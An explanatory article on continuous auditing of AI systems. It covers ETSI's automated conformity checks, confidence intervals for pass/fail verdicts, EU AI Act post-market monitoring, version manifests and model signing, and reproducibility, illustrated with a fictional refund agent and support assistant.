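# Continuous auditing of AI systems: versioning, tamper-evident logs, drift detection and independent reviews

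## What continuous auditing is and what it is meant to prove

Continuous auditing is the frequent, largely automated collection and testing of evidence about a system against requirements written beforehand. It lets an auditor reach a conclusion about the system and keep that conclusion up to date. Accountants developed the practice in the late 1980s for large computer systems that handled bills and payments. In artificial intelligence (AI), the aim is to find out whether the measures that keep a system safe, accurate and lawful keep working once people are using it. This requires a record of which version ran and what it did, automated tests that detect changes, and reviews by people independent of the organisation that runs the system.

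AI systems need continuous auditing because they change quickly. Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions through other software, to handle refund requests. The retailer requires an employee to approve any refund above €500 before it is paid. In January, an auditor tests the agent, finds that the rule held in every case tested, and signs a report. In February, the retailer switches to a newer model and rewrites the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each request. In March, it opens the service to business customers, whose claims are larger. Nobody has done anything improper, and the report is still accurate about the system tested in January. But the retailer no longer uses that system, so anyone who relies on the report in March is assuming that the changes did not affect whether the rule is followed.

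*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions about developers of the most capable models can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. If a single developer kept to that pace, it would release about three models between annual audits. Even an audit that ended on release day would cover the current model for less than a third of the year.

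An audit's conclusion can also become outdated even if the system hasn't changed. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In August 2025, it reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A safeguard that was adequate against the August attackers may have been inadequate three months later.

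### Controls, audits and dashboards

A control is a measure meant to keep a risk within limits, such as a filter, an access rule or the retailer's €500 approval step. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and undergoes the audit (EU law splits this role between a provider and a deployer). The auditor is whoever examines the evidence and reaches the conclusion, and may work inside or outside the operator. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the auditor's conclusion gives to people who cannot inspect the system themselves.

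A control can look sound on paper and still fail in use. Gomez and colleagues recount that before its 2017 breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited. Auditors therefore separate a control's design from its operating effectiveness, which means whether it worked throughout a period. Continuous auditing is valuable mainly for showing operating effectiveness, which is much harder to show than sound design because a control working on one day is weak evidence that it worked for the rest of the quarter.

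Operators already measure their own systems, often around the clock. This continuous monitoring serves management and is not an audit. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, gives three conditions for it: someone measures the process constantly, standards exist for how it should run, and managers learn of deviations soon enough to step in. A good dashboard meets all three conditions.

The retailer's figures for March show why. Its dashboard reports 1,000 refunds above €500 and 1,000 approvals, so 100% compliance. The auditor instead gets a list of outgoing payments from the bank, which shows 1,040 payments to customers above €500. The extra 40 were "goodwill credits", a category that was introduced with the February prompt and that the software never sends to the approval queue. The true rate is 1,000 out of 1,040, or 96.2%. The dashboard's numbers were accurate, but they covered only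 refunds that had passed through the queue, so the reported rate was nearly certain to be 100%.

The auditor started from the requirement, which concerns money leaving the account, and used the bank's list, which the refund team did not control. This becomes continuous auditing when software repeats the comparison every night and an auditor is responsible for what follows from the results. The audit may use the same measurements as the operator, and the auditor can also rely on the operator's monitoring once somebody has tested it.

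Published definitions of continuous auditing differ in emphasis. In 1999 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defined it as a method by which independent auditors give written assurance through a series of reports, issued at the same time as the events they cover or shortly afterwards. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) quote that definition in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* and define the AI version as a nearly real-time electronic support system for auditors that automatically assesses an AI system's consistency with norms and standards. They deliberately limit their term to the technical part of auditing. The older definition is a useful corrective because a test suite can run every night without anyone giving assurance.

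Under either definition, continuous auditing needs continuous access. Minkkinen and colleagues conclude that it therefore suits internal audit departments better than outside auditors for now. This is a problem because outsiders have the most reason to doubt an internal department.

### From a claim to a conclusion

An audit starts from a claim about a control, and the claim has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. "Our refunds are subject to human oversight" is too vague. A testable version would be "Between 1 and 31 March, no payment to a customer above €500 left the account without an employee's prior approval", which specifies the period and what counts as a breach.

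The evidence here is the bank's list of payments, the timestamped approval records, and the audit log, a time-ordered record of events from which an auditor reconstructs what the system did. The test matches each payment to an approval and checks that the approval came first. A careful auditor tests the evidence as well as the control, for instance by checking that the payments in the log add up to the bank's total. If they do not, finding no problems in the logged payments is only weak evidence that the control worked.

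The conclusion needs a date and conditions. For the retailer, the auditor might write that 40 of 1,040 payments in March lacked approval, so the control did not operate effectively, and that this finding applies to the agent with the February model and prompt. Conditions matter even more for a favourable conclusion, because people will go on relying on it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Their sample conclusion for the lowest of four levels of assurance is modest and makes the extent of the testing clear. It is that a three-week evaluation, with access only through the programming interface that customers use, found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

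Some claims need less frequent testing than others. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and monitoring configuration and day-to-day behaviour automatically. Gomez and colleagues reach a similar ordering by asking how quickly findings become outdated. Findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, because new ways of getting round its safeguards keep appearing, while findings about who has the authority to make which decisions stay current longest.

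Doing ordinary audits more often is not a realistic alternative to continuous auditing. Gomez and colleagues note that even quarterly cycles are rarely documented in high-risk industries, since a formal audit can take several weeks and a lot of the audited staff's time. Automation avoids that limit, but it needs heavy initial investment, and the automated audit tools need oversight themselves.

### Where the method comes from

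Groomer and Murthy proposed embedded audit modules in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989). These modules are sections of code inside an application program that capture information of interest to an auditor as the program runs. Groomer and Murthy demonstrated the idea on a relational database and gave the auditor an interface for reading what the modules had stored.

At about the same time, AT&T Bell Laboratories developed a Continuous Process Auditing System for the telephone company's internal auditors. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991) described it as a way to audit large, paperless, real-time systems. Software on a separate workstation extracted figures (the "metrics") from copies of the audited system's ordinary reports and compared them with standards. It raised an alarm when a figure went beyond its standard.

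Certain relations ought to hold between the figures. In Vasarhelyi's billing example, the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed data checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back. For example, if $10.0 million of invoices arrive, $0.3 million fail the checks and the value of invoices held back grows by $0.2 million, the company should bill $9.5 million. If it bills $9.1 million, the auditor knows something has gone wrong without opening an invoice. Vasarhelyi followed long-distance calls through seven such stages, from the magnetic tapes that carried call records to the printed bill. The quantity to check changed from tapes to call-minutes to dollars.

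As a result, tests that auditors would normally perform once a year ran daily, and the auditor stepped in only when an exception arose. Vasarhelyi acknowledged that the approach probably cost more to start than a traditional audit, and that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to know where to set the alarms. Setting alarms is even harder for AI. An auditor can calculate whether accounts balance, but no equation determines whether a chatbot replied well to an unhappy customer, so somebody must first decide what a bad reply is.

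The proposal to govern AI through audits of this general kind came from *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021), whose 20 authors worked in universities, companies and public bodies, including NASA and the reinsurer Swiss Re. A survey of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI had found transparency in 73 of them, but the paper argued that such principles gave little practical help to anyone building or running a system. It proposed independent audits based on risk assessments before a system goes into use, an audit trail of its operation, and adherence to the rules of each place and sector where it runs.

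Falco and colleagues drew on financial auditing, where outside examiners can turn laws and good practice into yes-or-no rules while protecting company secrets. They also drew on aviation's flight data recorder, which keeps evidence of what a system did and in what circumstances, for use after near misses as well as crashes. They expected insurers, courts and government agencies to handle enforcement. An insurer, for example, could refuse to cover an operator that kept no continuous logs.

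Both comparisons make auditing AI look somewhat easier than it is. Accountants had agreed principles to audit against, but Falco and colleagues acknowledged that minimum specifications for highly automated systems did not yet exist. They also stressed that people still have to investigate, by gathering testimony and interpreting it alongside the recorder's data.

Continuous auditing of AI was slow to enter practice. In 2022, Minkkinen and colleagues scored AI auditing tools and frameworks against six criteria for continuous auditing and found few directly suitable. According to *AuditMAI* (2024), which proposes the missing infrastructure, most AI auditing methods were still one-time audits by outside parties. The European standards body ETSI has since issued a specification for continuous auditing of AI, and some laws now require audits.

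### Four ways a conclusion can be wrong

A reader who relies on an audit's conclusion assumes that the auditor examined the right version, that the record was true and complete, that the measurements would have caught a change, and that the auditor was free to report the findings. If the reader gives each assumption a 95% chance of being true, and the four are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Even though each assumption is likely to be true, at least one would be false in nearly one audit in five.

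An auditor may examine the wrong version by accident. The retailer's engineers might, for example, provide a test copy that still has the January prompt. Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance requires auditors to verify that the system they examine is the one in use; at the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The usual tool for the comparison is a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from any piece of data. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another file to match. An auditor who records the prompt's hash in January can therefore tell in March whether the prompt differs at all. The auditor must still establish that the hashed file is the one that serves customers.

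A false or incomplete record can mislead an auditor even if they have the right version. Someone may backdate approvals, or the log may have no entry for goodwill credits. Hashes help expose later alterations, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. To find such an event, an auditor needs a second source, like the bank's list. Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels for whistleblowers and random sampling of logs. If a company refuses access without adequate reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

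The measurement can also miss a real change. An auditor detects change by comparing the current state with a baseline of reference data or behaviour, and the choice of baseline determines which changes the test can detect. Suppose 2% of the retailer's refund requests exceed €500 in January, and the share then rises by half a percentage point a week for 14 weeks, to 9%. If a monitor raises an alarm at a one-point rise, comparing each week with the previous week will never trigger it, but comparing each week with January will trigger it in the second week.

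The fourth failure is an auditor who is not independent. Gomez and colleagues point to internal auditors who examine controls they recently helped to design, and to outside firms that also sell the operator consultancy or tools. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Falco and colleagues called the reports of independent financial auditors trusted "with the exception of malfeasance and fraud", which is a large exception, and named Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An auditor who needs the operator's goodwill can measure everything correctly and still emphasise the 1,000 approved refunds and put the 40 credits in a footnote. The same auditor is also less likely to ask whether the test copy was current or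 where the log came from, so a lack of independence can hide the other three failures.

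## Turning a requirement into an automated check

Before software can test whether a company "protects personal data", someone has to decide what counts as a failure, where to look for it and how much of it to tolerate. Most of the judgement in continuous auditing goes into those decisions. ETSI's technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) gives a method for making them and running the resulting checks. The method covers one AI system at a time and produces a conformity status, the current verdict on whether the system meets its stated requirements.

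ETSI illustrates the method with a fictional company, ACME, which makes an assistant for customer support teams. The assistant reads customers' tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for a human employee. It might copy names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs, which could amount to a data breach.

### From a law to a number

The operator begins with scoping, which means listing every requirement that applies to the system, including laws, technical standards, contracts and its own policies. If two requirements conflict, the law comes first, then harmonised standards (European standards that turn a law's general demands into technical detail), then industry practice and internal policy. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires data protection by design, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ACME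 combines these two articles into one aim, to keep readable personal data out of outputs and logs.

The next step is operationalization, ETSI's word for turning that aim into something a computer can measure. ACME assigns the aim to two quality dimensions, privacy and accountability, and identifies the leak of personal data as the risk. Each risk needs at least one requirement or other countermeasure, and each requirement needs a metric and a stated testing frequency. ACME's requirement is that no readable personal data appear in answers or logs. Its metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects such data, and the highest passing value, called the threshold, is 0.5%. The scanner uses a machine-learning model to find names and a pattern search to find email addresses and phone numbers. It runs over the production logs and a sample of outputs, and ACME keeps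 the results for 180 days.

All these decisions go into a single machine-readable file. The file configures the software that runs the checks, and a human-readable version explains why each metric is included. ETSI wants stakeholders to approve the file before the checks begin, and again whenever the system, its data or the requirements change significantly.

The check turns "no personal data" into "personal data in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries". ETSI explains that zero would be ideal but is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that ACME's engineers documented a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. False alarms are a fair reason to tolerate some scanner hits but a poor reason to tolerate real leaks, and the metric does not separate the two. If the assistant produces 100,000 outputs and log entries a month, a rate of 0.3% means 300 hits, and the check would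 pass whether all 300 were false alarms or all 300 were customers' phone numbers.

### Running the checks

After the setup, software collects evidence such as logs, model parameters and data samples, calculates each metric and compares the result with its threshold. It produces a report that links every result to a requirement and to the law or standard behind it. If the results are within their thresholds, the system receives or keeps its conformity status; if not, whoever issued the status revokes or adjusts it. The operator corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked. ETSI's other example, a sales-forecasting model whose input data have drifted, ends with a temporary "non-conformant" status and a plan to retrain the model.

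Each round needs a trigger, either planned, such as a calendar date or a system update, or set off by an event, such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly. ACME's check runs weekly and whenever the company deploys a new version. When the specification launched in January, ETSI (2026) spoke of detecting problems in real time, but a leak that begins the day after ACME's weekly check can go unmeasured for six days. For the retailer with the refund agent, the February switch to a newer model would have started a round automatically. The new prompt would have started one only if the retailer's software treated prompts as part of the system, and the arrival of business customers would have started one only if somebody had set a trigger for unusual requests.

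In a conventional audit, more of the judgement comes after the evidence is collected. Under ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems, auditors establish the requirements for each audit, plan it, and spend a limited period interviewing staff, observing work and reading documents. They then assess what they found, write a report and later check that the operator dealt with the findings. ETSI keeps these stages but automates the collection and comparison of evidence, so nearly all the judgement comes before the first measurement. This makes verdicts quick and consistent, but a mistake in the setup repeats in every round. An auditor who interviewed the retailer's refund team might have heard about goodwill credits by chance, but a script that reads the approval queue will always miss them.

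A report can lead to a status in three ways. In a self-assessment, the operator reviews its own report and records the status. In a third-party assessment, the operator gives the report and the underlying evidence to an outside body, which reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits the report from either kind of assessment and decides whether to issue a certificate.

Outside bodies can receive the evidence through a programming interface. In the most automated form, the certification body's software monitors the incoming results and can renew or revoke the certificate at any time. ETSI calls this a "living certificate". Traditional audits take place every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* by Fraunhofer FOKUS, the German research institute whose staff developed the method. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch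 and Großmann, 2026) extends the idea to general-purpose AI models and to a declaration of conformity that is "continuously valid".

Under a living certificate, the operator is liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, while the certification body is liable for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially. The body could therefore apply the rules correctly and still certify the retailer on evidence that leaves out the goodwill credits. The certificate also needs a rule for evidence that stops arriving or no longer matches the system. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI according to its use, sensibly suggests that a claim should lapse if an alarm goes off, the running configuration differs from the certified one, or a fixed period ends.

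Few operators build every component themselves. The retailer might rent its language model from one company and its hosting from another. ETSI lets a buyer's software query a supplier's current status and use the answer as one of its own measurements. This creates a "chain of assurance" in which each company vouches for its own part. The buyer still has to check what a supplier's status covers. If three components each pass a check that allows leaks in up to 0.5% of requests, and their leaks never fall on the same request, the finished product may leak in up to 1.5%. A supplier may also have tested its component for a use very different from the buyer's.

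### Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act

ETSI designed the method partly to help companies comply with Article 72 of the EU AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements. Providers must base this monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The method's metrics, thresholds and regular reports could supply much of the required material, but ETSI acknowledges that the Act does not require providers to use its method.

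The law contains little more detail for now. The Act originally gave the Commission the power to adopt a harmonised template for the plan. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) removed that power in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The amending law also postpones the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 72 is outside the postponed sections and still applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, so it is unclear what a provider has to monitor until those requirements apply.

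### Does 0.3% pass?

ACME's report for 1 July to 1 August 2025 lists a leak rate of 0.3% against a limit of 0.5%, with the requirement marked "pass" and the system marked "conformant". It omits the sample size, which the verdict depends on.

Suppose the scanner checked 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and found personal data in three. Another 1,000 from the same month might easily have contained one such output, or five. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that about 95% of such ranges, over many samples, contain the true rate. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives a range of 0.10% to 0.88%. The true rate could be well above the 0.5% limit, so this sample doesn't show that ACME meets it. With 30 hits in 10,000 outputs, the measured rate is still 0.3%, but the interval is 0.21% to 0.43%, entirely below the limit. That result shows that ACME meets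 the limit, provided that the scanner is accurate.

Scanners miss things, however. If ACME's finds 80% of leaks and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3% corresponds to a true rate of 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375%. The top of the interval rises in the same proportion:

| Hits and sample size | 95% interval if the scanner finds every leak | Top of the interval if it finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.10% to 0.88% | 1.10% |
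| 15 in 5,000 | 0.18% to 0.49% | 0.62% |
| 30 in 10,000 | 0.21% to 0.43% | 0.53% |
| 150 in 50,000 | 0.26% to 0.35% | 0.44% |

If the scanner finds 80% of leaks, a larger sample can still establish a pass. If it finds only 60%, the true rate is 0.5%, right at the limit, and no sample will be large enough. When *t* is the true rate, *s* the share of leaks the scanner finds and *f* the share of clean outputs it flags by mistake, the measured rate is *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*). A scanner with many misses and many false alarms can therefore produce the same 0.3% as an accurate one.

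ACME could estimate *s* by planting known leaks and counting how many the scanner finds. Finding 90 out of 100 would be a good result, but the 95% interval would run from 83% to 94%. The pass at 30 in 10,000 holds only if the scanner finds at least about 86% of leaks, so even this good result would leave some doubt. Assuming the worst about both the leak rate and *s* at once may be too cautious, however.

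The table also assumes that the outputs are a random sample and independent of each other. If several came from the same ticket, or if one badly designed template caused most of the leaks, the uncertainty would be larger than the table shows. If the scanner had checked every output in July, there would be no sampling uncertainty about that month, though the scanner could still make errors.

ETSI requires operators to identify known sources of uncertainty, explicitly including the measuring tool if it contains AI, as ACME's scanner does. It only recommends quantifying the variability, for instance with a confidence interval, and ACME's report gives a verdict without doing so.

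### Allowing an inconclusive verdict

ETSI's method has three verdicts, compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant, and none of them describes three hits in 1,000 very well. Several proposals from 2026 add a verdict for inconclusive evidence. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, the tester sets the highest tolerable failure rate before the test. A claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound is at or below that rate. Otherwise it remains "unresolved", which explicitly does not mean safe. Strict limits require many trials under this rule. Even with no failures, a limit of 10% needs 29 trials and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995.

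The tester also needs a rule for separating inconclusive results from failures. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of a decision-making model, uses one for eight of its tests. A result passes if the whole 95% interval is on the safe side of the limit, fails if the measured value is on the wrong side, and is otherwise inconclusive. This puts the burden of proof on the operator. Eight hits in 1,000 would fail, although the interval of 0.41% to 1.57% includes some rates that ACME considers acceptable.

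Evidence can also be missing, or come from a system the operator no longer runs. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance tool built around RepoAudit, an AI program that searches code for bugs and whose findings can block a change. The researchers collected 80 runs of RepoAudit, 40 on each of two OpenAI models. When they switched from one model to the other, the tool withdrew the old model's evidence and changed the verdict to "inconclusive". The retailer's January test results would have lapsed in the same way when the February model went live.

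After a policy change, the tool recalculated one verdict in at most 1.1 milliseconds and 1,000 verdicts in at most 1.62 seconds, within the five-second budget. But Lupo and colleagues measured only speed, on one computer and with evidence they already had. They did not test how reliably RepoAudit finds bugs, and they note that their tool cannot correct a wrong label in the evidence it receives.

Lupo and colleagues leave the response to an inconclusive verdict to the operator's policy, which may block the software change or let it through as a recorded exception. An operator that always lets it through is in effect treating "inconclusive" as "pass". *Operational Identity* (2026) warns of a similar confusion when privacy rules or trade secrets keep an auditor from reaching a verdict. If such cases appear under the same heading as passes, a system that nobody can examine looks compliant.

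ACME could easily resolve its own case by scanning more outputs, but it should decide how many before looking at the results. Suppose its true rate is exactly at the limit, so each fresh sample has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If ACME keeps drawing samples until one passes, its chance of passing within ten attempts is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore permits extra sampling only if the tester planned it beforehand or uses a statistical procedure that stays valid when the tester checks the results repeatedly.

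### Who chooses the metric, and what it leaves out

Under ETSI's method, the operator chooses the metric, and better statistics do not help if it chooses the wrong one. The operator also defines the scope, sets the thresholds and runs the measurements. If ACME found a 0.5% threshold hard to meet, its engineers could document 1% as acceptable. The operator can also accept a risk, which removes it from the assessment.

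ETSI's safeguard is to make such choices visible. The operator must justify each threshold by the system's intended use and refer to its risk classification. Stakeholders approve the setup, and any outside auditor verifies or formally accepts the scope and the metrics. These requirements constrain the operator when someone outside the company has the expertise and authority to object. They are much weaker in self-assessment, where the operator is its own auditor and the duty to be independent has little effect. *R-BED* places evidence assessed by the operating team itself at the lowest of four levels of independence.

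Harmonised standards could prescribe test methods and thresholds, leaving operators fewer of these choices, and ETSI expects its method to work considerably better with such standards. The standards are late, and the Council of the European Union gives the delay as one of the reasons for postponing the requirements for high-risk systems.

Some requirements are hard to measure, no matter who chooses the metrics. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a conference talk on an early version of the method, Knoblauch (2023) acknowledged that operationalization can be subjective and that some aspects of quality are not measurable. He also listed the need for manual assessment as a limitation. In the 2026 specification, however, ETSI assumes that operators can turn the selected requirements into metrics for any type of AI system. It also tells them to select only sources that can yield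 metrics and allow continuous auditing, so the assumption holds partly because other sources are excluded. A duty that nobody knows how to measure, such as treating distressed customers with respect, may therefore be dropped during scoping and never affect the conformity status. Operators would do better to list these duties next to the status and have human reviewers assess them.

Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025), in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, turned requirements into automated checks for a system that answers questions about medical images and was trained on radiology pictures. They took the requirements from part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices by IG-NB, an association of German bodies that certify such devices. This proof of concept on one system supports the claim that some of an industry's existing questions can become measurements. It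 does not show how many of the others could, or whether a system that passed would be safe for patients.

An operator can also meet a metric without achieving its purpose. ACME's scanner looks for names, email addresses and phone numbers. A summary that mentions "the village's only dentist, off work with depression" contains none of these but still identifies someone. Combining outputs and log entries in one rate can also hide a high leak rate in the outputs. Suppose the scanner finds 20 leaks in 1,000 outputs and 10 leaks in 9,000 log entries. The combined rate is 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%, although 2% of the outputs contain personal data. ACME could lower the combined rate further by writing more log entries.

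ETSI requires every metric to relate demonstrably to its requirement, and every result to be traceable to the law or standard it serves. This lets an auditor see that ACME meant its scan to serve data protection by design. To find out whether it does, someone who understands the law has to read some of the text. That person could separate real leaks from false alarms among the 30 hits in an afternoon. Reading outputs that the scanner passed would take longer, because leaks among them are rare, but it is the only way to find leaks the scanner missed, such as the dentist example.

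## Versioning: knowing exactly which system was running

An audit's conclusion applies to one version of a system, and a model's name does not identify that version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Eleven services gave measurably different answers, and some differed from the original more than a different model would have.

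The model is also only one part of the system. The retailer's refund agent would behave differently on the same weights if it had a different prompt or wider access to the payment software. An auditor therefore needs a version manifest, which lists everything that determines the system's behaviour at a given time, with a hash or version number for each item.

| Item | What to identify | What an unnoticed change could do to the refund agent |
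|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every weight file and its numerical precision | A compressed copy may misread more claims |
| Training data | The exact snapshot used | Test cases may have leaked into training |
| Code | The application and its libraries | A new payment type may bypass the approval queue |
| System prompt | The full text, including templates | One sentence may exempt some customers |
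| Decoding settings | Temperature, length limit, random seed | Similar claims may get more varied answers |
| Retrieval index | The documents the agent can search, and the search software | An outdated refund policy may reappear |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool's definition, version and access rights | The agent may gain the right to pay without approval |
| Filters | Rules, thresholds and any filter models | More personal data may get through |
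| Inference software and hardware | Serving software, drivers and chips | Rounding differences may change the wording |

Unlike the other items, training data stop affecting the answers once training ends. They still belong in the manifest because an auditor may need them to explain a failure or check that the test cases were new to the model.

Two versions often run at the same time. Suppose the retailer handles 20,000 requests a day and tries a new version on 5% of them. Each day, 1,000 requests go to a version that isn't yet on the release calendar. The agent should therefore record the manifest's hash with every request in the audit log.

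### A change to one sentence

On 5 May, an engineer edits the refund agent's prompt, adding "except for business customers" to the end of the instruction "Send every refund above €500 to an employee for approval". The model and the release number stay the same. Overnight, software hashes each item, lists the hashes in a fixed order and hashes the whole list. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash formula, produces 64.

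| Item | 4 May | 5 May |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 7be2 | 7be2 |
| Code | 19c4 | 19c4 |
| System prompt | a05d | **e83f** |
| Tools and permissions | 52b7 | 52b7 |
| All other items | d610 | d610 |
| Whole manifest | 3f9a | **c271** |

The auditor only needs to compare the last line each night. If it differs, the lines above show where the change is. The hash cannot show whether the change matters, so the retailer also has to keep the text of both prompts.

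The method detects changes only to items listed in the manifest. If the €500 limit is stored in a separate settings database that the manifest omits, someone could raise it to €5,000 without changing the manifest's hash. Before relying on the manifest, an auditor could change a few settings in a test copy of the system and check whether the hash changes.

### From the training run to a logged answer

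Suppose the retailer downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can obtain), trains it further on past claims, and runs it on its own servers. Several records can connect that training run to a particular refund.

The first is a digital signature on the downloaded model, which lets the retailer check who released the files and whether anyone has altered them since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) announced a specification for signing models, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta and others. The signing software hashes every file and writes its own manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of file paths and their hashes. It then signs the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard format for signed claims about how people made or handled software. To verify a model, the software checks the signature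 and then recomputes the hashes, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*.

The signature has to belong to someone the retailer trusts. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties signatures to an identity such as an email address or a company's build account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person verifying a model states which identity they expect, so a valid signature from anyone else fails the check.

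After the retailer trains its own version, it needs a record of how it did so. Google (2023) points out that a signature leaves some questions about a model unanswered, and recommends adding SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for describing how software was built. The retailer's training platform would produce a signed build record showing that a particular training script, run on the downloaded weights and a particular snapshot of claims, produced the weight files with hash 7be2.

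The retailer then enters the new version in its model registry, a catalogue of versions, their approvals and where each one runs. It may also publish an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the system's components and their origins, usually in the CycloneDX or SPDX format. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, cautions that these formats document a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification, so an entry naming a dataset doesn't prove that the retailer used it. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, proposed a single signed manifest covering models, datasets and related files, which would at least identify exactly which files the retailer claims to have used.

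When the server starts, it verifies the signature, loads the weights and combines their hash with those of the prompt, tools and other items in a manifest. On 12 May, the agent pays a business customer €620 without approval. The log entry for that payment contains the manifest hash c271, which the auditor uses to find prompt e83f and its exemption. If the prompt doesn't fully explain the payment, the auditor can use the weights hash in the same manifest to find the build record and training data.

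The last step in this chain is the least reliable, because the server itself reports which manifest it used. A faulty or compromised server could load one model and log the hash of another. Sharif notes that current signatures cover stored files, and that no production system signs each output to tie it to a model version.

### Which changes should reopen an audit

A manifest shows every change, but most changes don't justify a new audit. In two areas of law, the distinction depends on whether somebody planned the change and had it assessed in advance.

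Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system after its release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented beforehand do not count. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations, according to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the legal newsletter datalawgy.

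The definition is hard to apply to systems that people can extend without retraining. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes the case of a general-purpose system that gains agentic capabilities in a high-risk field. Its weights might not change, yet it could now carry out decisions it previously only suggested.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what the maker should submit. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended modifications, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The maker can then introduce the covered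 changes without a new marketing application for each one, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

Suppose a company makes software that finds strokes in brain scans. It plans to retrain the software twice a year and release a new version only if it finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed test set. A version that finds 93% can be released under the plan. A version for children would need a new application whatever its score, unless the plan covered children.

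Neither regime is likely to apply to the refund agent, but the retailer could adopt the same approach. A new model, a wider permission or a change to the prompt's approval rule would reopen the audit of the €500 claim, while a new greeting would only trigger the routine tests. Someone other than the engineer who made the change should decide whether it reopens the audit, since the engineer on 5 May might have seen the exemption as a minor clarification.

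Small updates can also add up, as the weekly rises in large refund requests did, so each new version needs to be compared with both the last audited version and the one just before it.

### Replaying an old answer

An auditor with a complete manifest might expect to rerun an old request and get the same answer. A language model writes by repeatedly scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same request should produce the same text.

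In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reported sending a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. The lab received 80 different answers, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, according to msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*.

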